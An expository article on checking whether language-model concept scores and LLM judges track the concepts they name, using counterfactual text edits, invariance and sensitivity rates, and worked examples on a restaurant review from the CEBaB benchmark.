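# Counterfactual text edits as tests of language-model concept scores

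## Concept scores and the pipelines that use them

In work on interpretable text classifiers, a concept is a named, human-readable property that a text can have or lack, such as praise for the food in a restaurant review or a report of chest pain in a clinical note. A concept score is a number or label for how far a text shows that property. Language models now produce these scores in bulk, largely because human annotation is slow. Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* that an annotator may have to read an entire text to label a single concept. Some classifiers use hundreds of concepts. A simple formula then turns the scores into a prediction, and the scores that weigh most in the formula serve as its explanation.

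Counterfactual text editing tests whether a score measures the concept it is named after. The tester edits the text so that the concept appears, disappears or reverses, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the score changes as it should. The tester doesn't need access to the internals of the system that produces the score.

### One review and four concepts

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of restaurant reviews with human-written edits. It illustrates its data with a toy review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The labels cover four concepts: food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, and noise is unknown because the review does not mention it. The overall rating is four stars out of five.

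Write positive as +1, negative as −1 and unknown as 0, and a linear predictor of the star rating needs only a constant and one weight for each concept. In practice an algorithm fits the weights to reviews with known ratings. With weights picked for illustration, the predictor could be:

predicted stars = 3 + 1 × food + 0.5 × ambiance + 0.5 × service + 0.25 × noise

For the lobster review, the formula gives 3 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 4 stars. The review fell short of five stars because bad service subtracted half a star, whereas good service would have added half.

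A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts and then predicts its label from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for images, with experts writing the list of concepts by hand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one function that maps the input *x* to a list of concept values *c*, followed by another that maps *c* to the label *y*. Training the original version requires examples with known concept labels and known outcomes, and it reduces the errors in the concepts and in the final prediction together.

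The word "bottleneck" refers to the restriction that the predictor receives information about the text only through *c*. If a diner complains about the parking and no concept covers parking, the complaint can affect the predicted star rating only by distorting the score for another concept. The advantage of this restriction is that a person who sees that the service score is wrong can overwrite it and see how the prediction changes.

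A pipeline also needs a set of concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists fixed inventories and sets proposed by language models among the common sources. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) automate the choice of concepts by showing GPT-4 the examples that the current concepts fail to separate. For example, the concept "Menu Variety" separates two reviews that both praise the food and the atmosphere when one gives three stars because the menu is short and the other gives five.

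### Where the scores come from

The scorer is whatever produces the concept score. There are several quite different kinds of scorer, and their outputs can look the same.

The most direct scorer is a language model prompted with a question, which may call for a yes or no, a choice among categories or a rating. Tan and colleagues show the model three human-labelled reviews, one each for "positive", "negative" and "unknown", then ask it to choose among the same answers for a new review. Ludan and colleagues write a small record for each concept, containing its name and description, the question, the permitted answers, a guide to when each answer applies, and a table that converts answers into numbers. The model must also return the snippet of text that supports its answer. In their example record for a product's build quality, "positive" becomes +1, "negative" becomes −1, and both "uncertain"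 and "not applicable" become 0. A zero can therefore mean that the review does not mention build quality, is vague about it, or praises one part and criticises another, and the linear predictor treats these cases alike.

Madsen and colleagues publish a complete prompt for rating concepts from 1 to 5. The language model receives a passage and one or more concepts, each with a label and a one-sentence description, and returns a number for each concept with no explanation. A 5 means that the concept is central to the passage, a 4 that it is clearly evident with substantial support, a 3 that it has a reasonable connection and some evidence, and a 2 that it has a tangential link or a surface-level mention. A 1 means that the concept is absent, or that the passage uses related vocabulary without being about it. Madsen and colleagues use these ratings to audit concept labels from other stages of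 their pipeline, not as inputs to the bottleneck of the model they train. They count any rating of 2 or more as a success because they would rather keep a marginal concept than miss a real one. This threshold depends on distinguishing a surface-level mention from related vocabulary, which is probably the hardest distinction to make on the scale.

A presence rating also differs from the positive and negative labels of the lobster review. A scorer that followed the scale would give "service" the same rating whether the waiter was rude or friendly, because the review would be equally about service in both cases. The concept has to be "poor service" to capture the complaint.

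Prompting a large model for every text and every concept takes a lot of computation. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, calculate that labelling DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, would take about 267 million queries (560,000 texts times 476 concepts). They use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The concept score is the dot product of the concept's and the text's embeddings, which is large when the two embeddings point in similar directions. Scoring the largest datasets this way took about 1.6 hours, whereas a language model took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts.

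A text can be similar to a concept without containing it, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may not match human reasoning. They correct the scores using each text's known class. ChatGPT proposes concepts separately for each class, such as positive and negative reviews, and the correction sets a concept's score to zero for every text of another class. This raised the accuracy of the final predictions by 3.5 percentage points on average, but it can also remove concepts that a mixed review does contain. Suppose "rude staff" is on the list for negative reviews and the lobster review, with its four stars, belongs to the positive class. The corrected score for "rude staff" is then zero, although the review mentions a rude waiter.

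Sun and colleagues use these corrected similarities only to train a layer with one unit per concept on top of a smaller language model, and this layer then supplies the scores. They discard the layer's negative outputs because a negative value could mean either that the concept is absent or that its opposite is present. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, instead have a large model answer each concept question for a selection of texts and then train one small network per concept to reproduce the answers. Such a network takes little compute to run, but its score can be wrong either because the large model answered incorrectly or because the network failed to reproduce the answer. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that earlier bottleneck work used the language model's labels without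 measuring how uncertain they were, which raises the risk of errors from hallucination.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept off a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, build one by averaging the activations over texts that show the concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not. They treat the difference as the concept's direction. A new text counts as showing the concept if its activations lie further along that direction than the median text's do, so about half the texts count as showing it, however rare the concept is. Bhan and colleagues use the probe to help decide which concepts are detectable enough to enter the bottleneck. As Madsen and colleagues note, a working probe shows that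 the information can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

### A readable explanation can be false

Suppose a dashboard shows "poor service: 0.9" beside a low predicted rating. The reader will assume that the review complains about the service and that the complaint helped lower the rating. The dashboard doesn't show whether the score came from a prompted question, a dot product or a probe. If the score instead measures how unhappy the reviewer is overall, the predicted rating may still be right, since unhappy reviewers give few stars. But the explanation is false, and a restaurant owner who acts on it will retrain the waiters when the reviewer was unhappy with the fish.

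A correct prediction can hide such an error from anyone who checks only the labels. Yu and Zhao illustrate this with a Yelp review that complains about waiting. Their small predictor for service misses the complaint, and the mistake affects the concept for the overall impression and then the label, which is still negative but predicted with less confidence. In Bhan and colleagues' view, unreliable concept detection is enough to make a bottleneck model's explanations unfaithful, however simple the formula applied to the concepts afterwards.

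### Agreement with human labels

The usual check on a scorer is to have people label a sample of texts for the same concepts and compare the results. Ludan and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with crowd workers' labels. On restaurant reviews, the median correlation across concepts was 0.814, and the median rate of exact agreement was 89.3%. On a fake-news dataset, the corresponding figures were 0.317 and 54.9%. They attribute most of the gap to concepts that are hard to measure, such as "Fact Checking", where GPT-4 asserted that a text could be fact-checked although it had no outside sources to consult. Both results come from the same model and prompting method, so high agreement with people on one set of concepts is weak evidence of high agreement on another.

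How people compare a classifier with human labels matters too. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a study of how language models represent concepts such as ambition and envy, uses a prompted classifier to label its examples. Four annotators labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for both concepts. The researchers then kept only the texts with confident labels, and the classifier was right on 92% of those. That is a respectable result, but it covers only clear cases, and a working pipeline also has to score unclear ones.

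Sun and colleagues had workers rate how well the texts on which a concept's unit was most active fit the concept's name, which tests only the top of the range. Madsen and colleagues found that human ratings correlate with those of their language-model judge but run about 0.4 points higher on the five-point scale. A constant shift like this doesn't change a correlation, but it can matter a good deal when a cut-off determines whether a concept counts as present.

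Agreement shows that a scorer and a group of people tend to give the same answers on a particular collection of texts. It does not show whether the scorer's answer depends on the words about the service or on something that usually accompanies them, such as the review's general tone.

### The edit test on the lobster review

Editing only the words about the service in the review distinguishes these possibilities. The table gives the original review and three edited versions, all from Abraham and colleagues' toy example. The concept columns show the scores a sound scorer should return, and the predicted stars are calculated with the illustrative formula above.

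| Review | Food | Ambiance | Service | Noise | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 5 |
| Excellent lobster and decor. | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Changing the review to make the waiter friendly should move the service score from −1 to +1, and removing him from the review should move it to 0. Changing the review to make the lobster bad makes the whole review more negative but adds no information about the waiter, so the service score should stay at −1 while the food score falls.

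Suppose a scorer returns −1 for service on the original review, matching the human label, and −1 again after an edit makes the waiter friendly. The scorer would have passed a test on the original review alone. Its unchanged score on the edited version shows that, in this sentence at least, the score did not depend on how the waiter behaved.

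## What it means for a score to track its concept

The edits to the lobster review suggest a definition. A score tracks its concept, for a given kind of text, when it meets two conditions:

- When an edit changes the concept, the score changes in the corresponding direction.
- When an edit changes only other things, the score stays the same.

Let *s*(*x*) be the score of a text *x*, *c*(*x*) the concept's true value in that text, and *x*′ the edited text. The first condition requires *s*(*x*′) > *s*(*x*) whenever *c*(*x*′) > *c*(*x*), and *s*(*x*′) < *s*(*x*) whenever *c*(*x*′) < *c*(*x*). The second requires *s*(*x*′) = *s*(*x*) whenever *c*(*x*′) = *c*(*x*). A real scorer meets these conditions for only some edits, so testers measure how often each one holds.

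The conditions require different kinds of edits. A target edit changes the concept being scored and, as far as possible, nothing else, such as making the rude waiter friendly. An off-target edit changes some other property and leaves the concept unchanged, such as making the lobster terrible. A placebo edit, such as replacing "waiter" with "server", should alter no concept under study, and it shows how much the scores change in response to any edit.

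Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, apply nearly the same pair of conditions to language-model judges, which are models prompted to grade or compare texts. They point out that the same edit can be on target for one concept and off target for another. Making a sentence more formal is on target if the judge grades tone, but off target if it grades whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it is on target either, since changing "some" to "all" changes what a sentence claims, whereas rewriting a whole paragraph may not. Someone therefore has to decide what each edit did to the concept. Chen and colleagues used human annotators, because a language model might share the blind spots of the judges under test.

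### Earlier versions of the idea

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of personality and ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for two kinds of evidence that a test measures the trait it is named after. Convergent validity requires that independent ways of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity requires that the test not correlate too highly with tests of other traits.

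Their classic case is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its sense-of-humour subtest correlated at about 0.3 with each of two other social subtests, one on remembering names and faces and the other on recognising mental states, but at 0.48 with a comprehension subtest from a separate test of mental alertness. The social subtests correlated more strongly with a measure of something else than with each other, and the data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. A "service" score that follows the general tone of a review would fail in the same way.

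Correlations between scores across people or texts are a limited test, because the properties themselves can occur together. If restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, sound scores for food and service will correlate. An off-target edit avoids this problem by changing what a single review says about the food while keeping the service fixed.

The edits come from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language systems without access to their internals. Its invariance tests change something irrelevant, which should leave the output the same. For example, swapping place names in a tweet about an airline shouldn't alter the tweet's sentiment, but the output of Google's commercial sentiment model changed in 20.8% of such tests. Its directional expectation tests make a change with a known effect, such as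 adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet. Neither kind requires labelled texts, because the tester only compares two outputs.

The directional tests for sentiment are weaker than the first condition above. A model fails only when its score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1, so a model that returns the same score for every tweet would pass them all. Some of CheckList's other directional tests require a particular new label. Chen and colleagues argue that later research on language-model judges adopted the invariance tests but largely left out the directional ones.

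### Why agreement with labels is not enough

Scores can agree perfectly with human labels even when the second condition fails. Klein (2026) shows this with two hypothetical scores in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, a study of probes. Let *T* be the target concept, here good service, and let *N* be what Klein calls a nuisance, a different property that may correlate with the target, here good food. Both are 1 when present and 0 when absent. One score equals *T*, and the other equals *T* + 0.5*N*, so the second score also rises when the food is good.

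| Service | Food | Score *T* | Score *T* + 0.5*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 1.5 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.5 |
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |

The usual measure of how well a score separates two classes is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Under both scores, every review with good service ranks above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. With a cut-off at 0.75, both also classify every review correctly. Labelling more reviews would not reveal the difference between the scores, but editing the food in one review from bad to good would, because the mixed score rises by 0.5 and the pure score stays the same.

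The same argument works for any weight on *N* between 0 and 1. A weight above 1 puts some reviews in the wrong order, but the AUROC may drop only slightly. According to Klein's figures for the CEBaB restaurant reviews, food sentiment matches service sentiment in 80% of reviews in one service class and 73% in the other. The score *T* + 1.5*N*, which depends more on the food than on the service, misorders two reviews only when the one with good service has bad food and the one with bad service has good food. This happens in 0.20 × 0.27, or about 5%, of comparisons, so the AUROC is still about 0.95.

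A tester who also has labels for the nuisance can detect the problem without editing any texts. Klein takes only texts with the same value of *T* and measures the score's AUROC for separating them by *N*. This is 0.5 (chance) for the pure score and 1 for the mixed score. But the tester has to think of the nuisance first, and reviews with good and bad food may differ in other ways that affect the score.

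The labels may also be predictable from features unrelated to the concept. Chen and colleagues examined five public sets of labels that researchers use to check judges. They trained simple predictors on surface form alone: one on length, one on counts of things like punctuation, digits and hedging words, and one on short strings of characters. Four of the sets label the better response in each pair, while the fifth rates responses singly and so has no comparable figure. On the four paired sets, the best surface predictor picked the labelled response in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest rate, 67.4%, was on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes.

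The result shows that a judge can get part of its agreement with the labels without measuring the quality they name. It doesn't show that the labels are wrong, since people may prefer longer answers, and strings of up to five characters carry some content as well as style. In RewardBench, another of the sets, the designers tried to remove the advantage of long responses by making the chosen response no longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter response is correct for 59.7% of pairs in the released set.

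Chen and colleagues propose reporting a label set's validation power, which is people's agreement with the labels minus that of the best surface predictor. If people agreed with a set of service labels on 90% of reviews and a predictor that used only length agreed on 85%, a scorer's 88% agreement would be very little evidence that it tracks service. These four sets concern preferences between whole responses, so their percentages may not hold for concept labels. The check is easy enough to run on any labelled sample.

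### Invariance and sensitivity as rates

Chen and colleagues turn the two conditions into two rates. Invariance, *S*, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an off-target edit. Sensitivity, *R*, is the probability that it changes after a target edit:

*S* = Pr[*s*(*x*′) = *s*(*x*)] over off-target edits

*R* = Pr[*s*(*x*′) ≠ *s*(*x*)] over target edits

An ideal scorer has *S* = 1 and *R* = 1. A scorer that returns the same answer for every text has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, so it would pass every invariance test. A scorer that changes its answer after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. High sensitivity therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the invariance, and Chen and colleagues make it a rule never to report *R* without *S*.

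They also prove that every combination of *S* and *R* between 0 and 1 is possible, using a scorer that flips its answer at random, with one probability for target edits and another for off-target edits. This scorer needs information about the type of edit that no real scorer has. The proof shows that the definitions allow the two rates to vary independently, so a high *S* doesn't guarantee any minimum *R*. Finding out how the rates are related in actual models requires experiments.

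The constant scorer and the indiscriminate one both get 0.5 when the two rates are averaged. More generally, if a scorer changes its answer with the same probability *p* after both kinds of edit, then *R* = *p* and *S* = 1 − *p*, so the average is always 0.5. An average of 0.5 therefore means that the scorer doesn't distinguish target edits from off-target edits at all.

Chen and colleagues extend their objection to other single numbers, including the harmonic mean, though it is weaker there. The harmonic mean is 0 for both the constant scorer and the indiscriminate one, so any pass mark above zero excludes them. But it is the same for a scorer with *S* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.32 as for one with the figures reversed. The first changes its answer after most irrelevant edits and the second misses most changes in the concept, so a designer would need to repair them differently.

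### Comparing scorers at the same invariance

Many scorers return a number, so someone has to choose how large a change counts as a change of verdict. A higher threshold makes the scorer look more invariant but less sensitive, and a lower one does the opposite. Chen and colleagues call the set of (*S*, *R*) pairs that a scorer produces across all thresholds its frontier.

Comparing two scorers at their default settings can be misleading. Suppose scorer A has invariance *S* = 1 − *R*, where *R* is its sensitivity, and scorer B's invariance is 0.05 higher at every value of *R*. B is then the better scorer at every sensitivity. But if A's default gives *R* = 0.9 and B's gives *R* = 0.1, a table of sensitivities will rank A far above B. The table would not show that A's invariance is only 0.1 at that setting, or that B could reach the same sensitivity with an invariance of 0.15.

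The remedy is to compare sensitivity (*R*) at matched invariance (*S*). Commercial models do not expose an internal decision threshold, so Chen and colleagues ask each judge for a graded score and apply the cut-offs themselves. They then compare *R* at settings where *S* is at least 0.90. This rule only sets a minimum, and invariance at the chosen settings ranged from 0.906 to 0.979 across their seven judges. A judge near the top of that range might have been more sensitive at a looser setting.

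A score also depends on the grading scale. Each of the seven judges used at least seven distinct grades, but one used most of them so rarely that it had only two usable cut-offs. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of language models that score texts, tested five models on three tasks and changed only the format, range or sign of the rating scale. This moved about 20% of the texts into a different category. A sensitivity measured on a five-point scale therefore can't be used to predict how the same model would behave on a scale from 0 to 100.

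### Measuring how far a score moves

Klein measures how much the score changes instead of giving a verdict. CF*_T* is the average change in the score when an edit flips the target, and CF*_N* is the average change when an edit flips only the nuisance. Klein divides both by the average score of texts with the target minus the average score of texts without it. An ideal scorer has CF*_T* near 1 and CF*_N* near 0. A CF*_N* of 1 would mean that changing what a review says about the food shifts its service score by as much as the average difference between reviews with good service and reviews with bad service.

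Suppose half the reviews in each service class have good food. The score *T* + 0.5*N* then averages 1.25 with good service and 0.25 with bad service, a gap of 1. A service edit moves the score by 1 and a food edit moves it by 0.5, so CF*_T* = 1 and CF*_N* = 0.5. The pure score *T* has CF*_T* = 1 and CF*_N* = 0.

Klein computes the gap on texts in which target and nuisance are uncorrelated, because a correlation would make the contamination look smaller than it is. If 90% of reviews with good service had good food and 90% of those with bad service had bad food, the averages would be 1.45 and 0.05. The gap would widen to 1.4, and the same food edit would give a CF*_N* of only 0.36. Dividing by the gap also becomes unstable when a scorer barely separates the classes, because the gap is then close to zero, so Klein analyses only probes that separate them well.

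In calculating CF*_N*, Klein counts a change as positive when the score moves towards the class that the nuisance accompanies in the training data. If good food usually accompanies good service, a service score that rises when the food improves has a positive CF*_N*. The sign distinguishes a consistent dependence on the food from random movement, which tends to average to zero. It can also conceal a real problem, since a score that rises by 0.4 in one review and falls by 0.4 in another has an average change of zero. Klein therefore also reports |CF*_N*|, the average size of the changes regardless of direction. Random movement inflates |CF*_N*|, so one needs to compare it with its value for placebo edits.

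### Direction and the choice of edits

Unlike CF*_T*, the formula for *R* counts any change of verdict, including a change in the wrong direction. Suppose a scorer returns "good service" exactly when the service is bad and "bad service" exactly when it is good. Its verdict changes after every target edit and stays the same after every off-target edit, so it satisfies both of Chen and colleagues' conditions perfectly (*S* = 1 and *R* = 1) even though it is always wrong. This is why the definition at the start of this section requires a change in the corresponding direction. It is also a reason to keep comparing scores with human labels, which would immediately expose the reversed scorer.

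*S* depends on which off-target edits the tester tries. Chen and colleagues measured it by changing formatting, register and clause order. Suppose that a "service" score actually follows the overall tone of a review. Reformatting the review doesn't change its tone, so the score doesn't change and *S* is high. Making the waiter friendly improves the tone, so the score rises and *R* is also high. Only an edit that changes the tone through something other than service, such as the food, reveals the problem. The off-target edits need to change the properties most likely to accompany the concept, as Klein's do, and anyone who reports *S* should list the edits.

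The table below shows eight edits with invented scores for the concept "poor service". The concept counts as present when the score is 0.5 or more. The first review is the one about the lobster, the second is about getting a table, and the third is about a friendly waiter and bland soup.

| Edit | Kind | Score should | Before | After | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1: rude waiter → friendly waiter | target | fall | 0.80 | 0.30 | yes |
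| Review 1: rude waiter deleted | target | fall | 0.80 | 0.60 | no |
| Review 2: seated at once → waited an hour | target | rise | 0.20 | 0.70 | yes |
| Review 3: friendly waiter → rude waiter | target | rise | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| Review 1: excellent lobster → terrible lobster | off-target | stay | 0.80 | 0.95 | no |
| Review 3: bland soup → superb soup | off-target | stay | 0.55 | 0.35 | yes |
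| Review 1: waiter → server | placebo | stay | 0.80 | 0.78 | no |
| Review 3: soup → broth | placebo | stay | 0.55 | 0.57 | no |

Three of the four target edits change the verdict, so *R* = 0.75. One of those changes is in the wrong direction, because the verdict switches from "poor service" to "no poor service" when the friendly waiter in the third review becomes rude. Counting only correct changes reduces the sensitivity to 0.5.

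Three of the four remaining edits do not change the verdict, so *S* = 0.75. *S* would be 1 for the placebo edits alone and 0.5 for the food edits alone.

For the graded measures, the target edits move the score in the expected direction by 0.50, 0.20, 0.50 and −0.10, an average of 0.275. If the gap between classes is 0.50, CF*_T* is 0.275 ÷ 0.50 = 0.55. Making the lobster terrible raises the poor-service score by 0.15, which *S* does not count because the verdict stays the same. Making the soup superb lowers the score by 0.20. In both reviews worse food goes with a higher poor-service score, so the changes have the same sign. They average 0.175, and CF*_N* is 0.175 ÷ 0.50 = 0.35. The placebo edits move the score by 0.02 on average, or 0.04 of the gap, so the food edits have a much larger effect than a neutral change of wording.

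### Noise and sample size

A language model may give the same text different scores on different occasions, and a tester could mistake this variation for a response to an edit. Scoring each text again without any edit measures how large the variation is, which is called the noise floor. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines the judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and reports that an unchanged rerun altered the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out, so a tester who watched only that score would have missed them.

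Suppose a yes-or-no scorer changes its verdict 21.2% of the time when nothing has changed, and after 32% of target edits. Subtracting the first figure from the second would underestimate how often the scorer truly responds, because noise also reverses some real responses. If the scorer truly responds to a share *r* of the edits and the noise is independent of the edit, then 0.32 = *r* × 0.788 + (1 − *r*) × 0.212, which gives *r* ≈ 0.19.

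Setting a model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero doesn't always remove the noise. At temperature zero, Chen and colleagues' seven judges reproduced their own grades on identical items between 41% and 100% of the time. The judge at 41%, Claude Haiku 4.5, also had the highest sensitivity (*R*). Random flips could have raised its sensitivity, but they would also have lowered its invariance (*S*), which was 0.917. If noise affects both kinds of edit equally, it can explain only about 8 percentage points of that judge's *R*.

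Even a perfectly repeatable scorer has a noise floor, because edits that don't target the concept can still shift its scores. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), which compares models' bias scores across languages, a second run reproduced every score exactly. Translating the English texts into another language and back still shifted the scores, by a median of 0.002 through German and 0.010 through Japanese. Part of the difference between the two languages arose because the German round trip left 28% of the text fields unchanged and the Japanese one only 8%. A fair placebo edit should therefore change about as much text as the target edit. Klein's synonym swaps on restaurant reviews don't do this, as Klein acknowledges, because they change less text than the human rewrites they are compared with.

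Some researchers report their effects as multiples of measurement noise. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, derived and named six scores for how people phrase requests for advice. They ran a pre-registered experiment to test whether the scores differed as expected from their names. Five did, by at least nine times the variation between repeated measurements, but the sixth did not.

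The number of edits also limits precision. If 32 of 100 target edits change the verdict, the flip rate is 0.32 with a standard error of √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 100), or about 0.047. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.23 to 0.41. Two scorers with flip rates of 0.28 and 0.36 on separate samples of this size may well be equally sensitive. With 400 edits, the interval narrows to about 0.27 to 0.37.

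This calculation assumes that the edits are independent, but several edits to the same review are not. If the 100 edits came from 25 reviews with four edits each, and all four edits to a review always had the same result, the tester would have only 25 independent observations and an interval of about 0.14 to 0.50. Chen and colleagues propose averaging the results within each original text first, then across texts, so that the texts that allow the most edits, such as a sentence full of hedges to remove, don't dominate the result. To obtain an interval, they repeatedly draw random samples of whole original texts, each with all its edits.

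Low noise in a score is not evidence that the score tracks its concept. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two runs of the same model with the same prompt are about as similar as two methods can be, so agreement between them shows only reliability. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that nine of twelve essay-scoring models were highly consistent after scoring each essay once. Yet on three of four sets of essays, even the best model's error was larger than the disagreement between two trained human raters. Repeating the scoring would make the estimate more precise but would not correct that error.

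Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) report a more extreme contrast in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*. They had a language model score 348 submissions to a European consultation on AI regulation for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99 (1 means identical scores), but the scores correlated at only 0.03 to 0.18 with the same organisations' answers to survey questions on those subjects.

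But this doesn't show that the scores failed to track the texts. An organisation may write about a risk at length while reporting only mild concern in a survey, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina interpret part of the gap that way. A concept score can therefore be accurate about the text and still be a poor measure of the writer's views. Editing the expressions of concern in a submission would test whether the score follows the text, which a comparison with the survey can't do.

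### Effects on the label and use inside the model

Tracking concerns how a score relates to the text, so a score can track its concept even if the concept has no effect on the final label. If service had a weight of zero in the star formula from the first section, the service score could track service just as well, but editing the text to make the waiter friendly would not change the predicted rating.

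Conversely, a change in the predicted rating after a service edit is not evidence that the service score tracks service. The friendly waiter might have raised the ambiance score instead, so a tester has to check the concept scores themselves.

A probe that responds correctly to every edit does not show that the language model uses an internal representation of the concept. Klein therefore limits the claims for CF*_T* and CF*_N* to what a score tracks in the text. The model may well not use information that its activations contain. Chen and colleagues cite research that recovered from models' activations how definitely a text states a claim, but the judges in their own tests often gave the same verdict after an edit made a claim more definite. To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to alter the activations directly and see whether the output changes.

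## How the edits are made and checked

Sensitivity and invariance mean little unless the edits did what the tester intended. Suppose a tester asks for a version of the lobster review with good service, but the waiter in the edited text is still rude. A scorer that leaves its service score unchanged is right, but the test will record a missed change. The tester therefore has to decide the correct score for each edit and check that the edited text fits that score.

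### Five kinds of edit

The table shows five edits to the lobster review, most of them starting from the version with the friendly waiter. The last two columns give the correct scores on the three-way service scale (+1 positive, 0 not mentioned, −1 negative) and on a yes/no scale for the concept "good service".

| Edit | Before | After | Service | "Good service" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Excellent lobster and decor. | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 0 → +1 | no → yes |
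| Delete | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | Excellent lobster and decor. | +1 → 0 | yes → no |
| Negate | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | Excellent lobster and decor, but the waiter was not friendly. | +1 → −1 | yes → no |
| Reverse | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | +1 → −1 | yes → no |
| Weaken | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | Excellent lobster and decor, and fairly friendly waiter. | +1 → +1 | yes → yes |

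On the yes/no scale, deletion and negation give the same answer for "good service", because neither edited review shows it. But in the CEBaB reviews, Abraham and colleagues found that readers' star ratings fell by an average of 0.98 when service went from positive to negative, and by 0.53 when it went from positive to not mentioned. A predictor can't reproduce that difference if its only information about service is a yes or no to "good service". Adding a second concept, "poor service", or a third answer, such as "not mentioned", would solve the problem.

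Negating a word doesn't always reverse a sentence's meaning. Most readers would take "the waiter was not friendly" as a complaint, but "the waiter was not rude" only rules out rudeness. For the second sentence, the correct answer for "poor service" is no, but on the three-way scale people could reasonably choose 0 or +1. Testers who use such edits should ask several people for the correct score before running the scorer.

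A weakening edit does not change the correct score on either scale in the table, so giving the same score before and after the edit is not an error. Only a graded scale can show whether the scorer detects the change from "friendly" to "fairly friendly".

### Edits written by people

The practice grew out of two earlier kinds of dataset, which Chen and colleagues cite among the precursors of their method. Contrast sets are test examples that people have altered slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. Counterfactually augmented data adds examples altered in this way to the training set alongside the originals, to stop a model from relying on features that merely accompany the correct answer.

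CEBaB remains the main human-written collection for concepts in reviews, and researchers still used it in 2026. Abraham and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. A crowd worker received a real review from the booking site OpenTable and a goal, such as making the food negative or hiding what the review says about the food. The worker wrote the review that the diner would have written if only that aspect had been different.
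2. Five workers labelled each of the four aspects in every text as positive, negative or "can't tell".
3. Five workers gave every text an overall rating from one to five stars.

Editing turned 2,299 original reviews into 15,089 texts. An aspect label is settled when at least three of the five workers agree on it, and by that standard 99% of the edits achieved their goal.

The edits are often far from minimal. Edit distance, a common measure of an edit's size, is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) subtracts this distance from 1 to measure how much of the original survives. Making the rude waiter friendly replaces two of seven words ("but" and "rude"), so the distance counted in words is 2/7, or 0.29. Deleting the waiter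 removes three words, for a distance of 0.43. Abraham and colleagues counted in characters and found that the distances in CEBaB cluster around 0.28 and around 0.77, where most of the review is different.

A small distance doesn't guarantee that the changes are in the right place, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also measures the share of changes that fall on words people marked as evidence. In the lobster review, the edit changes "rude" to "friendly" and "but" to "and". If people marked "rude waiter", only the first change counts, and the share is one half.

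A bad edit can also pass a majority vote of labellers. A random sample published by Abraham and colleagues includes two versions of the same review. One was meant to express negative ambiance and reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The other was meant to hide the ambiance and reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of five labellers agreed with the goal in each case, so the pair counts as a change from negative ambiance to none. But the two texts differ in the diner's opinion of the whole afternoon. An ambiance score that rose from the first text to the second could therefore reflect the general tone, a possibility that an edit test should rule out.

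### Edits made by rules and by language models

A rule-based edit replaces words using a fixed list. It is easy to make and repeat, and the tester knows which words changed, but not how the meaning changed. Klein applied this method to online comments labelled for toxicity, replacing terms for Muslims or LGBTQ people with terms for Christians or straight people. These swaps should not change a comment's toxicity, but in many comments they changed a claim about the group. For example, a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple means something quite different if the couple is straight.

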